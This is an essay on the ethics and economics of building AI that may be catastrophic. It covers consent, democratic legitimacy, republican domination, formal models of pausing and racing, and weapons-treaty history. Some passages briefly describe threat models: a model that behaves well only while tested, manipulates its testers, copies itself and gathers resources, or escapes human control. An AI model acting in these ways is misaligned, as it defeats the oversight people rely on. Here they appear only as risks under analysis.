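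### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares this to the decision that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then faced about whether to release GPT-5.

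Häggström admits that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the potential gains and losses are far greater. The taxi driver also asked the passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks each difference strengthens the duty to hold back. The failure to ask clearly does, but it is less clear that the unknown probability does, because it could be far below 1 percent as well as far above it.

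The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, set at least one precedent for taking such a risk. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with its first bomb test in July 1945. The report is dated 1946, so its last sentence may not show exactly what they believed on the day of the test. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, said that the question needed more research, and released the model.

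Häggström would accept a small enough risk. If a model had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of ending civilisation, he would not mind its release, since crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global disaster. At one chance in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which seems like a lot for one product. But he hesitates to treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses can give absurd results. Some estimates of how many people could live in the future are so large that even one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> would mean trillions of expected deaths.

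The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson set his own at 2 percent, arguing that humanity faces many other dangers and AI might save it from some of them. Häggström says only that his own is far below the present risk, which he estimates at more than 10 percent. He accepts that others will dispute this estimate, but argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

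People can have different Faust parameters, but they can't act on them separately. A climber who accepts a 2 percent chance of death on a mountain doesn't impose that risk on friends who stay home, but if a developer builds a model with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, people who would have accepted no risk face the same 2 percent chance.

Häggström also warns against applying the figure to one release at a time. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new model from every other company. The chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 82 percent after ten releases and falls below half after 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2 percent, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

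This does not refute Aaronson, because his 2 percent was for AI development as a whole. The calculation also assumes that the risk from each release is independent. Suppose instead that every company uses the same training method, with a 2 percent chance that it makes all their models turn on people and a 98 percent chance that all the models are safe. Then the total risk stays at 2 percent, however many models the companies release. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, and later models may be more dangerous because they are more capable. Either way, a company that considers only its own next model will miss much of the risk.

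Häggström thinks developers' current tests cannot prove that a model is safe, because testers can try only a small share of the situations it will meet, and a clever enough model could behave well just for the test. These are good reasons for doubt, though a failed test can still reveal a danger. He also points out that testing a model means running it, which may already be dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people. If so, a check before public release comes too late, and the important decision is whether to train the model.

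### What a vote would add

Doctors justify putting patients at risk by explaining the treatment and letting each patient agree or refuse. But Asveld (2006) notes in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* that medical practice typically involves one patient at a time. If everyone affected by an engineering project had the same right to refuse, any one of them could stop it. Hansson describes the result as "a society of stalemates", in which one person stops another from driving a car and the other stops the first from burning coal. A weaker right would let the project go ahead, but Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call it informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

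Hansson also objects that asking people for informed consent means presenting them with a finished proposal, when they should also help work out the alternatives. For a new technology, that would mean involving them before development is far along.

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have prevented the technical progress that made societies rich. He still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", meaning a group's agreement, reached through an accepted procedure, that also binds the members who disagreed. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he saw neither condition met when he wrote.

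Part of his case for a vote is that AI is likely to disrupt every kind of work even if nobody dies. That seems too weak a reason to require one, and much weaker than the risk of extinction. Railways and the internet also changed most people's working lives, and few would say their builders needed a referendum.

But a vote doesn't solve the problem that Hansson found with informed consent. If 60 percent vote to go ahead, the other 40 percent face the same danger as if nobody had asked them. Nozick would say the majority can't give permission on their behalf, because a person's rights don't depend on whether most other people agree. People accept losing votes on taxes and roads partly because they can hope to win the next one, but they might not live to vote again if the decision could kill them. An American election would also exclude about 95 percent of the people at risk.

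Even so, a vote would be much better than a decision by one company, which profits from going ahead and so has a motive to underestimate the danger. Voters could refuse or set terms, such as independent inspections or a share of the income. Häggström's conclusion is most convincing as a minimum requirement. Developers of something this dangerous should have collective consent, and the outvoted minority should also have Hansson's guarantee of fair terms.

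*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece in Truthdig, makes a blunter version of the argument, calling the building of such systems without public consent "a form of tyranny". It recalls that Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, which never happened. The charge of tyranny concerns unchecked power more than danger, and some philosophers have made it more carefully.

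### Living under a power that nobody can check

Suppose developers could prove that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would treat everyone well. Robert Sparrow would still object. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) draws on republicanism, a tradition of political thought unrelated to the American party. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) explains republicanism's central idea using a slave whose kind master never interferes. If freedom means only that nobody gets in a person's way, this slave is free. Republicans say he is not, because the master could interfere at any moment and would answer to no one. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power domination.

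In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that even a pet with a kind owner is free only as long as the owner allows it. People in that position would have to keep guessing what the computers wanted and try to please them, as employees do with a boss who can fire them on a whim.

On Pettit's account, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively challenge its decisions. Asking people what they want and then doing it, as a friendly superintelligence might, would not be enough. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but most writers on superintelligence doubt that anyone could overthrow a machine so much cleverer than its makers.

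Sparrow argues that even if engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm people, it still could if it wanted to, so people would still be dominated. This is the least convincing part of his argument. If the design really rules out the desire, the threat seems imaginary, and Sparrow concedes that the case stretches republican intuitions to their limits. His doubt that anyone could build in such a limit is more convincing. A machine with a fixed idea of what is good for people might also have the wrong idea, and nobody would be able to correct it.

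Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it. But someone might knowingly accept a loss of freedom in exchange for a much longer life, and republican theory does not show that this would be a mistake. Hamilton reports a republican argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because a program has no will of its own and, unlike an official, never gets hungry or proud. They add that citizens must keep control of whoever runs the program. Their argument applies to software that allocates housing by known rules, but not to a superintelligence with its own goals.

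The political philosopher Seth Lazar applies the republican worry to AI. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he measures a party's power over others by how strongly it can affect them, how much of their lives it reaches and how many people are subject to it. He counts exposing people to risk as a way of affecting them. By that measure, a company that can decide to train a dangerous model has power over billions of people, whatever the model later does. Lazar adds that a system that learns for itself and acts faster than its designers can control may itself hold power. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. They warn that if the public does not influence the work now, it may never get another chance.

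Republicans have reason to want more than a single vote. A majority that approved a superintelligence nobody could later overrule would give up everyone's power to object, including its own. Mill held that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified letting him choose, and such a vote looks similar. Republicans would have less objection to a model that can be switched off, as long as people outside the company could insist on it.

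### Forgone cures and inventions without votes

Patients with incurable diseases may have the best reason to complain about this caution, since AI might help find a cure while they are still alive. Aaronson's 2 percent rests on the idea that not building AI is also dangerous. Lazar takes this danger seriously too in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, which says that AI could lead to worldwide authoritarian rule or worse, or could be the best hope of escaping the crises liberal democracies already face.

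One answer is that Hansson's right protects people against risks that others impose, and nobody imposes a disease. That won't satisfy the patient, because a government that bans the research is also acting, and the patient may die as a result. The taxi example is a better guide. Suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. A 1 percent chance of a fatal crash may now be worth taking, but the driver should still ask, because all three passengers would be in the crash and the sick one may not want to endanger the others. So the harm from delay can change what people ought to answer, but it rarely removes the duty to ask them. AI companies plan their models months ahead, so they have more time to ask than a driver who may have only seconds.

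Others object that inventors have never needed a vote. The blogger Andy Masley is very worried about AI concentrating power, but in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* calls the complaint that AI is not being built democratically a fuzzy idea with "ominous implications". Nobody voted on the printing press or the electric light, and a majority might have rejected inventions it later valued. A general rule that new technologies need public approval would make every inventor depend on popular opinion.

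This is a good argument for leaving most AI products alone. It is much weaker for a model whose own makers think it might kill everyone, since few past inventors believed that about their work. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and that Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere didn't ask anyone's permission either, but they are a poor example to follow. Samuel (2024) cites the Roman proverb "What touches all should be decided by all" and compares superintelligence with sending messages to alien civilisations, which some people want to subject to democratic debate because a hostile reply would affect everyone.

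### Does using AI count as consent?

Samuel also considers the objection that "our use is our consent". According to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Google's Gemini had more than 900 million, and Meta reported a billion for its assistant. These figures are reasonable evidence against Truthdig's claim that the public does not want AI.

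User numbers show much less about whether people consent to the risk. Even if nobody used more than one of the three services, about five billion people would use none of them. A person who pays a taxi fare agrees to the ride, but not to jumping the bridge. Someone who asks ChatGPT to check a letter has accepted a model that already exists, and may know nothing about the next one or what its makers fear it could do. Most users have not had the risk explained to them, so they can hardly have consented to it in Mill's sense.

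Refusing would not protect them either. A person who closes an account loses the service but still faces the same danger. Like the 100 workers, some people may use AI at work only to keep up with their colleagues.

A very large boycott could slow a company by reducing its income, so people who pay for its chatbots may bear some small responsibility for what it builds next. But at most they can accept a risk for themselves, and have no authority to accept it for their neighbours. Noema proposes using the same chatbots to hold a worldwide public consultation, in which people could say directly what they want from AI.

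## Formal models of when to build, wait or stop

Whoever has the right to decide about a dangerous technology, whether a company or an electorate, must choose whether to build it now, later or never. Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice mathematically. The simplest models assume a single decision-maker who wants the best for everyone. The answers change when several developers can each act alone, and again when the developers are rivals.

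### The value of waiting

Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe. It brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a harm of 1,000 if it isn't. The expected value of building it now is (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −10, so someone who had to make a final decision today should not build it.

Now suppose that a year of study would reveal for certain whether the technology is safe. The developer can wait, then build it if it is safe and drop it if it isn't. If a benefit that arrives a year late is worth, say, 95 percent as much, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5. Economists call the gain from keeping a decision open its option value.

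This result depends on the loss being permanent. If the developer could repair the damage for 20, building now would be worth 90 − 2 = 88, slightly more than waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better only if repairs cost more than 45.

The value of waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. A developer who knows no more after a year faces the same bad gamble, and the best choice is still not to build, which is worth zero. Waiting would still be worth 38 if the study had only an even chance of detecting a danger, provided it never raised a false alarm. If the chance of detection were one in ten, waiting would be worth nothing.

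Researchers therefore have good reason to wait if they can learn about a danger from theory or weaker systems, but waiting achieves little if the danger appears only in use, as Collingridge feared. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and includes a compromise, in which a company pays for a small trial to learn things it would not learn by waiting, and decides about full adoption later. This is sensible for a payroll program, because a failed trial does limited damage, but it is much less reassuring if even testing an AI model can be dangerous, as Häggström warned.

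Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model in the world, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far its abilities advance. A pause in training postpones the danger from stronger models, but not the danger from the current one. If safety researchers learn nothing during the pause, it only adds months of exposure to the current model.

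Gan works through a scenario in which AI goes from automating its own programming to outdoing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of it. To keep the risk below roughly 1 percent a month, safety researchers would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, which means halving it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. If a rival would overtake the laboratory after a year's delay, the laboratory has 30 months in total. It will therefore either exceed the risk limit or be overtaken if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

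Growing computing power reduces the losses from the delay. In the scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that spends the first year on safety can then run its original research programme on an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for more safety work. Gan calculates that such a plan could reduce the 75 percent risk to 8 percent, while customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and a regulator would have to choose the rule before finding out.

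### Learning while a technology spreads

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) add learning to a model of a whole economy. Every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and in that case some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the main example, the chance of an eventual disaster falls from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40.

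The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then extend it slowly to the others. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. If the damage would be less than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster.

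Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax its use or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

In this model, people learn at the same speed whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more, which would be a reason for some experiments. A more serious limitation for decisions about development is that the model assumes someone has already decided to build the technology and keeps working on it, so it improves at a fixed rate even if nobody uses it. The model therefore supports a slow roll-out, but gives little guidance about a technology that is dangerous as soon as it exists.

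The economist Joshua Gans also modelled learning about a technology's harms, and found that making developers pay for damage afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand, because courts can use knowledge that regulators did not have at the start. But like Nozick's compensation, liability can't work for a disaster that kills everyone.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) left out learning and asked how much risk of extinction people should accept to get richer. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of running it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption. The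 gain is 10 percent, so the AI is worth running. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption. They should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2 percent.

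Jones also considered a single choice between adopting AI and never adopting it, with all the risk coming at once. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent, because well-being has an upper limit. On a scale where death is 0 and present American life is 6, unlimited consumption brings a person only to 7. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, the gamble is worthwhile when the chance of survival is above 6/7, so the risk can be up to about 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide some of the same gain safely, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

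Poorer people gain more well-being from the same increase in consumption, so Jones would expect them to accept more risk than richer people. Two people who agree exactly about the danger could still have different Faust parameters.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) used a similar approach. It concluded that when γ is above 1, which the paper considers realistic, a planner who cared about everyone would in nearly all scenarios avoid AI that transforms the economy, unless it was almost completely safe.

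Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated that Americans should be willing to pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, this willingness to pay could justify spending 5 percent of national income annually. A fuller model supports spending at least 1 percent in most scenarios, even when it gives no weight to future generations. These figures assume that the spending would reduce the risk enough.

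### Longer lives and the cost of delay

In the table, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than unlimited wealth does, at least when γ is 2 or 3, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

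The surgery comparison is a strong reason not to refuse AI forever but a weaker reason to hurry, because a patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. In the table, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so a year's delay adds about half a percentage point to each living person's chance of dying. If researchers could use that year to lower the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, the delay would save more of the people now alive than it killed. If they learned nothing, more people would die. Counting people not yet born would strengthen the case for a useful delay, and Bostrom warns in the forum version of the paper that it leaves out important considerations of this kind.

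Jones acknowledged that it might be best to wait until the risk had fallen, but his model did not include that option. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include it. In 2025 he reported an error in his code and, after correcting it, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Ten careful developers

A single decision-maker who waits can be sure that nobody builds the technology in the meantime, but when there are many developers, one may build it by mistake even if they all mean well. Suppose ten laboratories could each build something that would do more harm than good. Each assesses it honestly and independently, and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build it. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 65 percent.

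*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. Its general formula for the chance that at least one developer makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is each developer's chance of making it and *N* is the number of developers. With 30 laboratories, the chance rises to 96 percent. One of the paper's historical examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few "could do little harm". He released at most two dozen, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

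If the ten laboratories voted, and built the technology only when at least six were in favour, the chance of this mistake would fall to about 0.015 percent. That figure assumes their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same misleading study, they would be wrong together 10 percent of the time, and a vote wouldn't help. AI companies read much of the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so a vote among them would probably help, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

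Requiring unanimous agreement causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the project is good, and each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any laboratory can veto the project, at least one will do so 65 percent of the time. Under the six-vote rule, the project will be blocked about 0.16 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, where each of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the others support.

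A developer who cannot arrange a vote can still be more careful. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer imagine being the most optimistic member of the group, and act only if the project still looks good. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that developers can learn from what others haven't done. A laboratory that sees that nine capable rivals have left a project alone should consider whether they know a reason not to pursue it. In AI, this evidence may be hard to interpret because the rivals may just be slower.

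A vote among only those able to build the technology excludes anyone who thought it too dangerous and so never acquired the ability, which biases the result towards building. It also excludes most of the people who would be harmed. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including both groups but do not settle who should vote.

The main objection is that many good things have come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting without majority support. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that acting alone may have been useful in the past because people were too obedient to authority.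 The objection is much more persuasive for leaks and new ideas than for a machine that could do permanent damage.

### Rivals who cut corners

Real developers also want to win. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution finishes first. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much they mind losing. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

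A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster. When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, these effects balance at a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that value is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and a higher μ means that ability matters more relative to corner-cutting. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

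Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a team that stops alone, but their formula gives an estimate of the result. With five teams and full enmity, one team's departure lowers the risk only from 80 to 75 percent, and the team gives up its only chance of an outcome it values. With half the enmity, the risk falls from 60 to 50 percent, and the departing team's expected result rises slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. But this assumes that the other four take more precautions when they have less competition. If they don't, the departing team's expected result is only 0.20.

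*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how two rival firms respond to each other when each can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is slight, both firms race. If it is severe enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of danger, both firms would be better off slowing down together, and they can sustain that cooperation, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing.

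These models lead to conflicting conclusions about secrecy. With two teams and full enmity, Armstrong and colleagues get a risk of 50 percent when nobody knows anyone's ability and 67 percent when everyone does, because a leader who knows a rival is close takes fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new AI models makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. AI companies can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide to whether an agreement would last.

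*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a case in which the usual economic reason for firms to delay, that a mistake would be expensive, does not apply. If a rival is about to build an AI with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a firm that holds back still faces that 10 percent. The size of the disaster therefore gives it no extra reason to wait, while the fear of losing gives it a reason to hurry. In the two-state model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a pause gives a state time to make its AI safer, and self-interest can lead states to a moratorium under some conditions. Restraint makes more sense when it reduces the total danger than when the rival will create the same danger anyway.

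*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a pause by the leader in AI development alone with a pause by both the leader and its rival. In the model, the leader is six months ahead, and the most dangerous period of development would take 18 months at full speed. If the leader stops alone and works on safety, it has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 29 percent. If both sides stop, the chance is 6.7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. The risk is lower with a mutual pause partly because it can last longer.

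### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up", and his results change greatly with them. If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the loss from a year of AI is 0.12, while the gain is still only 0.10. Even with γ at 1, people should then never start, whereas at 1 percent they should continue for 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Gan relies on the judgments of one forecasting group. Agreement between models based on the same few guesses is therefore weak evidence that the guesses are right.

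The models can still show which disagreements matter. In the example of the technology worth 100, lowering the danger from 10 to 9 percent changes the value of building now from −10 to 1. But a year of conclusive study is worth about 86 either way, so people who disagree about that percentage point should still agree to wait. They do need to agree that the study would be conclusive, which may be easier to investigate than the size of the danger.

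Larger disagreements do change the advice. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent should wait for the study, but someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should build now, because the loss from the delay would outweigh the risk. The calculation can't show which estimate is right.

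## Weapons treaties that moved from banning use to banning development

Governments have often had to decide whether to restrict a weapon without knowing how likely or severe the harm would be. In 1925 they agreed not to use poison gas, but they could still make it. In 1972 they agreed not even to develop biological weapons, which raised the questions of where development begins and how to tell if a state was cheating.

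### Poison gas and the Geneva Protocol

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War. At a conference on the arms trade in May 1925, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. The plan failed, and governments settled for the Geneva Protocol, in which they promised not to use gas in war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that industry used the same chemicals every day, and the delegates had no good way to tell a military shipment from a commercial one. An export ban would also have left countries with large chemical industries fully armed and the rest without any gas of their own.

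One expert had advised that a peacetime chemical plant could switch to making weapons "almost overnight", according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). The delegates concluded that trade controls would achieve nothing until everyone had agreed not to use gas.

Controlling research seemed even less practical. In 1920 a League of Nations commission of military officers had called a ban on laboratory research out of the question. The British politician Robert Cecil hoped publicity would reduce the danger. The League considered asking scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas, but its committee on intellectual cooperation couldn't think of a way to persuade them.

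Poland insisted that the Protocol also cover germ warfare, although experts advising the League had doubted a year earlier that germs would have much military use. The Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski argued that an army could not confine a disease after releasing it, so the disease would reach the whole civilian population whatever the attackers intended.

### The right to retaliate

Each party to the Protocol bound itself only towards the other parties. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, added that their promise would lapse if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke the rules. In effect, they had promised not to use gas first. A government that plans to retaliate with gas needs a supply of it and scientists to keep it up to date, so the Protocol gave governments no reason to close their laboratories. According to Arms Control Law, the share of independent states with an offensive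 gas programme was highest just before the Second World War.

Italy used gas in its war against Ethiopia, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. The US government declined to intervene, explaining in a telegram to its envoy, *The Secretary of State to the Minister Resident in Ethiopia (Engert)* (1936), that it had signed the Protocol but never ratified it. But states generally respected the ban in the Second World War, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*. President Franklin Roosevelt warned in 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first.

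Unlike Germany's main enemies, Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas. This suggests that fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas in war at least as much as the promise not to use it did. It also explains why governments would not rely on the promise alone and give up their stockpiles. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, although both countries had been parties to the treaty for half a century.

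### Biological weapons and the test of purpose

Negotiators tried for years to abolish chemical and biological weapons together. In 1969 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons alone, and the United States agreed. The Americans argued that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and kept them to deter attack, so governments would be reluctant to give them up without proof that others had done the same. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally and ordered a plan to dispose of the American stocks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The treaty was the first to ban the development of a whole class of weapons, and few generals relied on the weapons it covered.

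Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), each state undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins, unless a peaceful purpose such as medicine or protection justifies both the type and the amount. The article also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Because the ban applies "in any circumstances", a state may not keep a stock for retaliation.

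Legality depends on purpose, so a flask of anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a bomb factory. The drafters therefore did not need to list forbidden germs, and the ban covers organisms discovered or engineered since 1972. Zanders traces the idea to technical committees of the League, which had looked for a way around the problem that defeated Burton's export ban.

The Convention does not restrict research. Drafters removed the word "research" from an earlier version, a decision Walker (2012) examines in *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped from the Draft*. One likely reason, according to Goldblat (1997) in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, is that civilian research is hard to distinguish from military research. But in biology, research is also hard to separate from development. A research laboratory can develop a warfare agent, which others can then quickly produce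 in large amounts.

In a British dispute of 1968, the biochemist Ernst Chain defended university projects paid for by the defence laboratory at Porton, including work on the structure of ricin, a plant poison. He called them fundamental science with little or no connection to biological warfare. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, agrees that such studies were sound biology but considers them weapons research too, because working out a toxin's structure is a step towards making it. Leitenberg thinks outsiders can often tell what a research programme is for, but only if they start with some assumption about the government's intentions, which are usually what an inspector is trying to discover.

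The Convention also contains no express ban on using biological weapons. The original British draft had one, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1971). The final text leaves use to the Geneva Protocol, and Goldblat adds that a state cannot use a weapon without possessing it. When Iran proposed adding the ban on use to the Convention in 1996, many governments objected because they feared reopening the rest of the text.

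### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and was one of the three governments entrusted with its official documents. It falsely declared that it had no biological weapons while running a very large secret programme, partly inside institutes that appeared to do civilian work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons of mass destruction, says the programme "supposedly" closed that year.

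Nobody had the right to inspect the site. The Convention does not require states to declare what they own or prove that they have destroyed anything. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but it must bring evidence, and the permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can each veto an investigation.

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating an inspection system. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, they still disagreed on many points in early 2001, including how much inspectors could see on a visit. The United States rejected the draft that summer. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that an effective Convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, though they see little chance of this soon.

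Inspectors would have made the Soviet deception harder, but they might not have ended it. Goldblat points out that counting materials does not work for substances that a small group can quickly produce in large quantities. Inspectors also cannot see hostile intentions, and defensive work can look the same as offensive work at some stages.

### Chemical weapons and inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended purpose. The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague. Members must declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and regularly visit civilian plants that handle dangerous chemicals.

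In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. The Geneva Protocol achieved much less. Governments could give up their deterrent because inspectors were checking that others did the same.

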